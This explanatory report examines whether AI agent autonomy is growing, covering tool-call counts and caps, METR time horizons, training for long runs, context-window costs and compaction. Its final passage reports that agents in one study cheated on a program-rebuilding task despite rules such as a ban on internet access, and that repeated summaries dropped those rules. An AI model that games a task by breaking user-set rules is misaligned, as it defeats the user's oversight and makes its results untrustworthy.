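# Is AI agent autonomy growing faster? The evidence from tool calls, session length and task length

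## What an agent run is and what can be counted in it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the loop and lets the model run commands, search the web, read and edit files or send messages. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, are coding agents. A programmer types a request, and the agent works on it for seconds, or in rare cases hours, before returning control to the programmer.

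Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, uses "autonomy" informally to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, meaning the model, the user's habits and the design of the product. That makes autonomy hard to put into one number. Claims that it is growing, or growing faster than before, are based variously on the number of tool calls, the running time, how rarely a human steps in and the difficulty of the finished work. These measures can move in different directions within a single piece of work.

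### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, rules about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which responds with either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request such as "run this shell command in this folder". The harness, not the model, runs the command, then appends the call and its output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

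Bolin calls everything between the user's message and that closing message a turn, and notes that one turn could include hundreds of tool calls. The closing message may report a finished job, or it may ask a question, in which case the work resumes in a new turn once the user answers. A run, meaning one continuous attempt at a task, can thus span several turns, and a session includes all the turns of one piece of work. The user can also interrupt the agent, or the harness can end the run at a preset limit on time or text. Every step lengthens the prompt, which eventually approaches the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. Harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary.

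### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers or acts. Early versions did this thinking at the start of a run. According to an older Anthropic notebook, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would think before its tool requests but would not think again after the results came back, until the user's next message. Developers who wanted the model to pause and think mid-task could add a separate "think" tool, but Anthropic has since advised against this in most cases because the built-in thinking improved. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 can think before the first tool call and again after each result, according to Anthropic's current notebook. Anthropic calls this interleaved thinking.

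Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* uses an example to compare reasoning only before the first tool call with reasoning between calls as well. A user asks how much revenue 150 units at $50 each would bring in, and how that compares with average monthly revenue. The model has a calculator and a database. In the older pattern, it reasons once, gets 7,500 from the calculator and then 5,200 from the database, and answers that the total is 44% above average. In the interleaved pattern, it also writes a line of reasoning after each result. The answer is the same because the first plan was right. Interleaving should matter more when a result contradicts the plan, since the model can work out what went wrong before it makes the next call.

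Anthropic points out that a model can make successive tool calls without interleaved thinking; interleaving changes where the thinking appears. The harness has to pass the thinking back with the tool results if the model is to use it later in the run. Anthropic requires developers to return it unaltered, and Codex does something similar with encrypted reasoning records.

### A bug fix in ten tool calls

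Suppose a program for managing subscriptions crashes on any customer who signed up on 29 February, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The agent runs the failing test (tool call 1), searches for the function that calculates renewal dates (2), reads that file (3), reads the test (4) and searches for other code that uses the function (5). The test would pass with any valid date, so the agent stops and asks whether these customers should renew on 28 February or 1 March. The programmer replies seven minutes later. The agent edits the function (6) and reruns the test (7), which now fails with a different error. It reads a second file (8), edits it (9) and runs the full test suite (10). All the tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished.

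The harness's log shows ten tool calls, one intervention and, say, three minutes of running time, two spent generating text and one running tests. Including the programmer's seven-minute delay, the session lasts ten minutes. Anthropic's method for Claude Code times each turn from when the agent starts to when it stops, so it would leave out the delay, which falls between two turns.

The fourth number is not in the log. How long would a skilled human have needed? Somebody has to do the job by hand, or estimate it. Say the answer is 30 minutes. Small changes to the set-up then pull the four quantities apart:

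| Version of the run | Tool calls | Elapsed time | Interventions | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 3 min | 1 | 30 min |
| Model generates text 2.5 times as fast | 10 | 1 min 48 s | 1 | 30 min |
| Full test suite takes 40 minutes instead of 50 seconds | 10 | about 42 min | 1 | 30 min, plus the wait |
| Three sub-agents take over call 5 and make eight calls each | 36 | about 4 min | 1 | 30 min |
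| User must approve every call | 10 | 3 min, plus the waits | 11 | 30 min |

The second row uses the speed-up from a real product, Anthropic's Fast Mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6, which generates output 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary version. Switching to it shortens runs but doesn't make the agent less autonomous. The slow test suite lengthens a three-minute run to more than 40 minutes. A human would have to wait for the same tests and so would also take longer, even though the bug is no harder to fix.

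Sub-agents are separate agents to which the main agent hands part of the work. The fourth row's total of 36 calls, up from ten, includes the three handovers. The sub-agents work in parallel for about a minute while the main agent waits, which adds one minute to the elapsed time and three to the agents' combined working time. At OpenAI, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agent use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, where a workday means eight hours of continuous work by an agent. That is about 46 hours of agent work per researcher in a 24-hour day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. The total is evidence that researchers delegated a lot of work, but not that any single run lasted long.

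The number of interventions depends heavily on settings. Claude Code by default requires the user to approve each action, and switching that off removes ten of the eleven interventions in the last row even though the model is the same. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models or more trusting users could explain the fall in interventions.

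What an observer can count also depends on how much of a run they can see. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it owns the product. When other companies build agents on its models, Anthropic receives separate requests that it cannot reliably join into sessions, so for those agents its researchers study single tool calls.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Of the four, human time comes closest to measuring how hard the work was. The main source for it is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human time as a common scale for models of very different strength. That work led to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also sorts research tasks by human time,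 into bands of two to four and four to eight hours, but those hours are estimates by the company's staff.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks under generally the same instructions as the agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three programmers fixed the subscription bug in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, the geometric mean (the cube root of the three times multiplied together) would be 30 minutes. If the slowest had taken four hours instead, the geometric mean would be 52 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 97. The contractors come to each task with little background, so METR likens its figures to the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. The person who wrote the subscription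 program would already know the code and might find the bug in ten minutes.

The time people take to complete a task may not track its difficulty at all. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan pointed out to Rein, a METR researcher, that people who know how to multiply 67 by 34 on paper take a couple of minutes, and people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may take about as long, yet the second seems harder. Rein answered that METR wants to factor out such expertise. Models already solve olympiad problems that very few people can, but still fail at mundane tasks with several steps. He argued that time among people with the relevant expertise may be closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to something like agency, though he called that idea difficult to make precise. This is a reasonable defence for a study of autonomy, but it also means that human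 time should not be read as a measure of general intelligence.

The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, describes it as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents that succeed at a task typically finish several times faster than a human, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. The bug fix above, which took three minutes instead of 30, is an example. Anthropic's researchers found the same gap when they compared their records with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put the model's horizon at nearly five hours of human work, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The researchers warned against comparing the two figures directly, because one measures human time and the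 other machine time, and because users interrupt the agent and it pauses to ask questions.

A large number of tool calls can mislead in a similar way. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could do them at the same time. Its idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system where each fix exposes another fault that makes sense only given what came before. Calls 7 to 9 of the bug fix are a small example of this.

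### When growth counts as acceleration

Each of these quantities can be tracked over time, and a chart of any of them may look explosive without showing acceleration. A quantity that grows exponentially follows

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is its value at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, this is a straight line, and its slope depends only on d. Growth accelerates if d gets shorter as time goes on, so that the line bends upwards.

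Starting from the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and a doubling time of seven months, the formula gives ten hours after seven months, 20 after 14 and 40 after 21. The third step adds four times as many hours as the first, but growth is not accelerating, because d stays at seven months. For the end of 2026, 13 months after the start, the formula gives 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, likewise put the older trend's value for that date at somewhat less than 20 hours. A doubling time of four months would give about 48 hours by the same date.

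The formula also shows that an error that scales all the human times equally changes the horizons but not d. If the human times in METR's data were all double the true values, correcting them would halve every horizon and leave d unchanged. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found much the same with the actual data. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it could make the slope itself wrong. This could happen if, for instance, METR's harder tasks went to stronger programmers, and the published data do not allow a test of that.

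"Faster than trend" can refer to either of two trends. The usual baseline is the growth of task length over 2019–2025, for which METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or roughly seven months. The other is the pace since 2024, which METR put at 89 days in the same update. The two periods overlap, so the long-run figure already includes some of the faster growth. A doubling time of four months in 2026 would be a clear acceleration against the first baseline and a slowdown against the second. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, this ambiguity led her to raise her median guess for the end of the year to 24 hours.

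Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That baseline falls entirely within the years of faster growth, so the claim is bolder than one measured against 2019–2025. METR added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent doubling would come from the choice of baseline.

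## Limits on the number of tool calls

Tool calls are the easiest of these quantities to count, and during 2025 several developers announced how many their agents could make in a row. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what limited the number of calls. The product may cap it, the model may lose track of the task once a run gets longer than those it was trained on, or the person paying may not want to spend more. A higher number points to a more capable model only if the model's ability was the limit before.

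### How Cursor's cap rose from ten calls to none

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In an early version, the agent stopped after ten tool calls, and a notice from Cursor told users that this was because the feature was experimental. A user quoted the notice in *Get rid of agent limit*, a thread on Cursor's forum, where someone else soon reported that the cap had gone up to 25 and was still too low. *Tools*, an older page of Cursor's documentation, also gives a limit of 25 calls per session. A user who reached the cap could press "Continue" to get more calls. Each press counted as one request, and Cursor's plans limited requests. A job of 100 calls would have taken three presses and used four requests.

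The agent carried on when told to, so the cap did not mark the point where the model stopped being useful. Users argued about the cap's purpose in another thread, *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*. One defended it, saying that tool call results pile up in the prompt and can confuse the model, and that every call adds to Cursor's costs. Another objected that 50 calls add the same amount of text whether or not someone presses a button halfway through. That objection seems right, which leaves cost as the better explanation.

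Cursor's next change also suggests that the reason for the limit was cost. In *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, a Cursor employee explained that customers on the new Pro pricing now had a cap of 200, because under that pricing more tool calls used up more of the customer's monthly allowance. Team plans and older Pro subscriptions stayed at 25, so two customers using the same model on the same day could have caps that differed by a factor of eight. According to its current documentation, Cursor no longer limits the number of tool calls in a task.

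The old cap may not have applied to every model either. In *O3*, a bug report on a June 2025 build of Cursor, a user asked the agent to create 30 numbered files and edit them one after another. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the agent went past 25 calls without stopping. A second user hoped that Cursor would not fix this, and suggested capping only failed calls or identical calls in a row, since the cap was presumably meant to catch an agent stuck in a loop. *December 2025* (2025), release notes from the automation software company UiPath, also gives infinite loops as a reason for a cap that customers can set themselves, along with cost and running time.

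Cursor raised its cap from 25 to 200 tool calls with a new price plan, and the increase required no change in the models. On a chart, Cursor's caps of 10, 25 and 200 would still look like very fast growth, because the step from 25 to 200 alone is three doublings.

### Settings in the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces

Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can choose their own caps. Many of these caps count "turns", but a turn here is usually much shorter than in Bolin's account of Codex. In the Agent SDK, its software kit for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code, Anthropic defines a turn as one pass through the loop, in which the model writes a response and the harness runs any tool calls in it. OpenAI's *Running agents* uses the larger unit, treating a whole run as one turn of the application, but the `max_turns` setting in OpenAI's own kit counts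 passes.

A single pass can include several tool calls or none. In Anthropic's example, an agent repairs a file with failing tests. On the first pass it runs the tests, on the second it reads two files, on the third it edits one file and reruns the tests, and on the fourth it reports that it has finished. That makes four passes and five tool calls. With `max_turns` set to two, the run would have ended before the edit.

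Some default limits are low, according to copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation on other sites. Tessl lists a limit of ten passes for version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK. *Tool Use Concepts* gives a limit of ten iterations for the loop that Anthropic runs on its own servers when a model uses tools such as web search.

| Interface | Setting | What it limits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | `max_tool_calls` | Calls to built-in tools in one response, all tools together | Optional |
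| OpenAI, Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Passes through the loop | 10 by default, according to Tessl |
| Anthropic, Agent SDK | `max_turns` | Passes through the loop | No limit unless the developer sets one |
| Anthropic, Agent SDK | `max_budget_usd` | Spending, including that of sub-agents | No limit unless the developer sets one |
| Anthropic, API | `max_uses` | Uses of the web search tool | 10 in Anthropic's example |
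| Anthropic, API | Built-in limit | Iterations of the loop on Anthropic's servers | 10 by default, according to *Tool Use Concepts* |

An agent can do more than ten steps of work under Anthropic's default limit of ten. When the loop on its servers reaches the limit, Anthropic returns the unfinished response with the label `pause_turn`, and the developer's software can send it back so that the model continues. A run of several hundred steps could pass through many such pauses. Cursor's "Continue" button also resumes a paused run, but a person has to click it. OpenAI's kit instead raises an error when a run exceeds `max_turns`, and the developer has to handle it.

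A cap can also fail to work. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reports setting a maximum of five calls for a model built for long web research and often counting more than 100 completed searches. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since, but anyone who used the cap to estimate the number of calls would often have been too low by a factor of more than 20.

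Anthropic's `max_budget_usd` setting limits the combined cost of the main agent and its sub-agents, rather than the number of calls. When the total reaches the limit, Anthropic refuses to start new sub-agents and stops those running in the background. The total can slightly exceed the limit because the cost of a response is known only after the model has produced it. Without any limit, the agent runs until the model finishes by itself. Anthropic considers that fine for well-defined tasks but warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. It recommends setting a budget for agents in commercial use.

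The number of tool calls an agent can make on a fixed budget depends on prices. If a model pass costs ten cents on average, five dollars covers 50 passes. If the price drops to two cents, the same budget covers 250. The agent's runs could then become five times as long without any improvement in the model.

### How training lengthens a run

Raising a cap or budget to 600 calls doesn't help if the model repeats old searches or forgets the question by its fortieth call. Developers have increased the number of calls models can use productively mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely.

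*MiroThinker* (2025) gives an unusually full account of this. It covers the MiroMind Team's open research agent, which searches the web, reads pages and runs code. The team trained the model in three stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce recorded runs by other models, one thought and one tool call at a time. No tools ran during this stage because the recordings already contained the results. In the second, the team gave the model pairs of runs on the same question, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer, and trained it to prefer the correct one. The team set no preferred number of steps because it had found that such rules introduced bias.

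Only in the third stage did the model work with live tools. It attempted each question several times, and a second language model graded the answers. The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage of attempt i = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and G is the number of attempts. Training then makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

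Suppose the model tries a question four times. Two attempts stop after ten calls and give a wrong answer, for a reward of 0. The other two keep checking until call 60 and get it right, for a reward of 1. The average is 0.5, so the long attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the short ones −0.5. Training then reinforces every step of the long attempts, including the choice at call 10 to search again instead of answering. The reward includes correctness and a penalty for bad formatting, but doesn't depend on length. Runs get longer because longer attempts at hard questions are more often right.

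After reinforcement learning, the model used tools more often, but the team reports that some of the extra calls added little or repeated earlier ones. The advantage applies to a whole attempt, so a wasted search in a successful run is reinforced as much as a useful one, which may explain the unnecessary calls. The team filtered out the worst cases, such as successful runs with redundant retries or more than five network failures in a row.

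Long runs also make training harder. When some attempts take a few rounds and others take hundreds, a system that waits for all of them is idle most of the time. *MiroThinker* therefore updated the model as soon as enough attempts had finished and put the unfinished questions back in the queue.

OpenAI has released fewer details about o3, which came out in April 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and the smaller o4-mini how and when to use tools. It also reported that it had increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking during use tenfold, and that performance was still improving.

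### The maxima that developers have stated

The most widely repeated figure for o3 comes from the launch livestream. In Coconote's transcript, an OpenAI speaker says the company had seen the model make "like 600 tool calls in a row" on a very hard task. Buntz (2025), reporting for *Research & Development World* that day, attributed the remark to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's written announcement does not include the number, and it says the models typically answer in under a minute. Making 600 calls in a minute would require ten calls a second, so this run was far from ordinary.

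The other two figures date from November 2025. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the Chinese company's open model can make 200 to 300 sequential calls without human help. Willison (2025) dates the model's release to 6 November in *Kimi K2 Thinking*. The MiroMind Team reports that MiroThinker v1.0 can make up to 600 calls per task, compared with fewer than 100 for earlier open models.

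| Date | System | Stated maximum | What the number is | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | About 600 | A spoken remark about a run on a very hard task | Calls "in a row" |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 200–300 | The developer's claim; its tests allowed 300 steps for search tasks and 120 for exam questions | One agent, in sequence |
| November 2025 | MiroThinker v1.0 | 600 | The limit in the developer's tests | One agent, in sequence |

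OpenAI's number was reached at least once. MiroMind's is the most that its test settings allowed, and the team doesn't give the length of its longest run. Moonshot AI's upper figure of 300 is the same as the step limit in its search tests, so it may reflect where the company stopped the agent more than where the model would have failed. The same model had a limit of 120 steps on the exam questions, and Moonshot AI allowed fewer tool calls in the ordinary chat on its website to keep the service fast. One of the company's showcase examples, a doctoral-level mathematics problem, took only 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls.

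None of the three numbers is a sum across parallel agents, but such sums are easy to produce. Kimi K2 Thinking has a "Heavy Mode" in which it makes eight attempts at once and combines them into one answer. If each attempt used 300 calls, the total would be 2,400, but the longest sequence would still be 300. Handing work to sub-agents also makes the total larger than the longest sequence, as it did in the bug fix.

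Even a count for a single agent can combine separate attempts at a task. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a later version of the MiroMind agent that works in episodes. When an episode ends without an answer, the agent starts again with only the original question in its prompt, partly to avoid running out of context. Three episodes of 200 calls would add up to 600 calls, but no episode could build on an earlier one, so the longest continuous attempt would be 200 calls.

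### Whether more calls give better answers

If allowing more calls reliably improved results, a rising maximum would be worth tracking despite these faults. The MiroMind Team argues that allowing more calls does improve results, and calls the effect "interactive scaling". As evidence, it compares two versions of its 30-billion-parameter model on four sets of difficult questions. One version had only imitation training, and the other also had reinforcement learning. The second version made many more tool calls, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points higher on average.

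Both versions in this experiment could make up to 600 calls, and only their training differed. Reinforcement learning may have taught the second version to write better search queries or recognise wrong answers, and those skills could have raised its accuracy on their own. The extra calls probably account for some of the gain, since a model can't verify a fact on a page it never opened, but the comparison can't show how much. Measuring their effect would require testing one trained model on the same questions with limits of, say, 50, 100, 200 and 600 calls. OpenAI came closer to that test when it found that o3 keeps improving with longer to think, but that result concerns thinking time, not the number of tool calls.

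Scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, suggest that the limit on tool calls explains little of the difference in performance between models. With the same limit of 600 calls, the *MiroThinker* models with 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters scored 31.1%, 41.2% and 47.1%. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, scored highest, at 60.2%, with a limit of 300. Each developer tested its own models with a different harness, so the 13-point gap between the top two scores is approximate.

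Longer runs also give the agent more chances to go wrong, and success can fall as the number of steps grows.

### Programs that make the calls

All of these counts assume that the model decides on each call. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a feature in which the model instead writes a short JavaScript program that calls the tools. The program can run calls in parallel, repeat them in a loop, and make one call depend on the result of another, all without returning the intermediate results to the model. OpenAI runs the program in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, so it can reach the outside world only through tools the developer has allowed. When the program finishes, it returns a result that is usually much shorter than the raw data.

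In OpenAI's example, the model writes one program that looks up a product's inventory and demand at the same time and calculates the shortage. With 42 units in stock and 31 requested, the shortage is zero. This single decision by the model results in two tool calls, which the log lists along with the program and its output. Each call carries a label linking it to the program.

To handle 500 products instead of one, the program needs little more than a loop. It then makes 1,000 tool calls, more than any maximum in the table, but the model still decides only once. The model doesn't read the results as they arrive, so it doesn't need to be able to stay on course over those 1,000 calls. In the long runs that Moonshot AI describes, the model reasons between calls and changes its plan based on the results.

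OpenAI recommends programs for predictable stages of work, where code can filter, sort or combine the results. It advises developers to let the model call tools directly when each result should affect the next decision, or when an action needs a human's approval. If developers follow this advice, routine calls will move into programs. An agent's total number of calls could then rise a great deal, because loops are easy to write, while the number the model makes directly could fall for the same work.

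Even before programmatic tool calling, a coding agent could change 500 files with one shell command, and the log would show a single call. But programmatic tool calling leaves a record of which calls came from a program, and OpenAI suggests that developers measure the model's turns separately from tool calls. A published maximum that doesn't separate them could refer to either turns or tool calls.

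### No growth rate from these figures

The table of stated maxima can't be used to estimate a growth rate, because the result depends on which models are compared. The maximum was about 600 tool calls for o3 in April 2025 and 600 for MiroThinker in November, which would mean no growth in seven months. Comparing o3 with Kimi K2 Thinking instead would give a decline of at least half.

MiroMind's own comparison gives the opposite impression. Going from fewer than 100 calls to 600 is more than 2.6 doublings. If the earlier open models were six months older, the maximum doubled at least once every 2.3 months. If they were a year older, it doubled at least once every 4.6 months. MiroMind doesn't date the earlier models, so both rates depend on a guess. The increase would also only show open models catching up with a number that OpenAI had already mentioned in April.

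The three figures show that by the end of 2025 at least two developers had each built a single agent that could work through hundreds of tool calls in sequence. They do not show how fast the number of calls is growing, because one is a remark about a single run, another is a claim that matches a test limit, and the third is a test limit. None is from 2026. More figures of the same kind would not help much. Measuring growth would require counting the calls that successive models make on the same tasks without a cap, with calls from programs and sub-agents counted separately.

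## How a long run is kept going: context, saved state and cost

A run of 600 tool calls, like the one OpenAI described for o3, can produce more text than fits in a context window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The harness has to shorten the text as the run goes on, which loses information. Every call also costs money because the model rereads the text.

### The arithmetic of 600 calls

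Take a model with a window of 200,000 tokens. The instructions and tool descriptions use 20,000, and each call adds 2,000 for the model's reasoning, the request and the result. The window is full after

(200,000 − 20,000) / 2,000 = 90 calls.

If compaction then replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary, the next stretch starts at 30,000 tokens and lasts 85 calls. The whole run needs six compactions (90 + 6 × 85 = 600). Real harnesses compact earlier. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual trigger at 90–95% of the window, and *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that compact well before the window is full because models get worse as it fills. With a trigger at 90%, the first stretch lasts 80 calls and each later one lasts at most 75, so the run needs seven compactions.

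Without caching, the model processes the entire prompt from scratch on every call. Over the first 90 calls it reads

90 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 89) = 1,800,000 + 8,010,000 = 9,810,000 tokens,

although the text itself is only about 200,000 tokens long. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so a run twice as long costs much more than twice as much.

Caching removes most of this expense. The provider stores its processed version of the prompt and reuses it on the next call, so only the new text needs full processing. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to a five-minute cache and $0.20 per million tokens read from it.

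| First 90 calls | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching, all input | 9,810,000 | $4.00 | $39.24 |
| Caching, tokens stored | 198,000 | $5.00 | $0.99 |
| Caching, tokens read back | 9,612,000 | $0.20 | $1.92 |

Caching cuts the input bill by 93%, from $39.24 to $2.91. Over all 600 calls, input costs about $20 with caching and about $270 without it. Output is extra, at $20 per million tokens. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each call, output adds 90 cents to the first stretch.

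How much caching saves depends on the pace of the run. In the bug fix with a 40-minute test suite, the five-minute cache would expire while the tests ran. Storing a 200,000-token prompt again costs $1.00, while reading it from the cache costs 4 cents. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, at $8 per million tokens stored, which saves money for agents that often wait on slow tools.

### Larger windows

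The simplest remedy is a bigger context window, since nothing has to be discarded. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Google has offered a million tokens since Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI with GPT-5.4 in March. For most of its recent models, Anthropic now charges the usual rate per token however full the window is, though the small Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception above 100,000 tokens.

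A million-token context window would hold 490 of the calls in the example, but the model would read about 249 million tokens over those calls, 25 times as many as in the first 90. With caching, the input would cost about $55, compared with about $17 for the same calls in a 200,000-token window with five compactions. A developer with a million-token model may therefore still choose to compact early.

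Models also differ in how well they use text from far back in the context window. One common test hides eight similar passages in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76% at a million tokens. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, reports 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5 near that length. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens. However, finding a passage is much easier than working with everything in the window, and models score lower on tests of whole tasks.

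### Accuracy as the context fills

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents the same 15 kinds of office task in environments of growing size. In one task, an agent gathers exam dates from a course website and a mailbox and enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers varied the number of courses, announcements and emails so that the agent had to read from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each size had 75 task instances, and a script checked the final files and databases.

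| Success (%) | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

The agents' logs contained errors that were rare in short contexts. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Beyond 96,000 tokens most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read.

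These figures probably overstate the effect of context length by itself. A catalogue of 200 products takes more work than a catalogue of 20, even for an agent with perfect recall. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a context window of only 200,000 tokens, so at the largest size the harness cut off the oldest text. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Tests that come closer to isolating length find smaller losses. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models answering questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points, mostly because models more often made up answers about things not in the documents, though one model lost nothing. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a study in which web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in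 a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, although the information they needed was still in the context window.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, disputes that context length is the main cause. She gave nine models sequences of up to 32 operations, such as updates to account balances. In one condition she shortened the history but kept the number of steps the same, and success fell faster as sequences grew. However, her models were mostly small or old, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and sequences this short use little of a context window. The result is therefore better evidence that carelessly shortening the history does harm than that long contexts are harmless.

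### What compaction loses

In compaction, a model, often the agent's own, summarizes the whole history. According to Anthropic's documentation, its servers do this automatically when a prompt passes a set threshold, and later requests leave out everything before the summary. Claude Code prompts the model to include design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a secondary account of the company's guide. The harness also reloads the five files the agent opened most recently.

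In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent could still finish a task after its history was summarised. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of 12 models cut the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and was allowed as many actions as the successful run had taken from that point. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across the 12 models, and 68.5% of the time with summaries from the best one, Claude Opus 5.

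The test is severe because the coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens. A summary a tenth as long has only a few hundred tokens, which leaves much less room for detail than the 10,000-token summary in the example above. The agent also had no spare actions, so re-reading one file could make it fail the task. The failures still show how flawed summaries affect an agent. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. When a summary presented a guess as an established fact, the agent often stopped too early.

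The loss from compaction also depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web search, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came early to 34.6% when it came late, because the evidence existed only in the conversation. In coding, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because much of the work was already in the files by the time of late compaction.

Salle and colleagues tested frontier models on longer runs, with tasks such as reproducing a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program from its executable and manual. They varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run on average. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the trigger. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60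 at 260,000 tokens and above. The study covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed small effects.

Its second finding, that repeated summaries lose the user's rules, is more worrying. The program-rebuilding task came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the model was told to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the last, so a lost rule doesn't return. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The loss did not explain the cheating the researchers saw, which began before the first compaction. A harness could prevent much of the loss by copying the user's original message unchanged into every new context, as Chen and colleagues did in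 their test.

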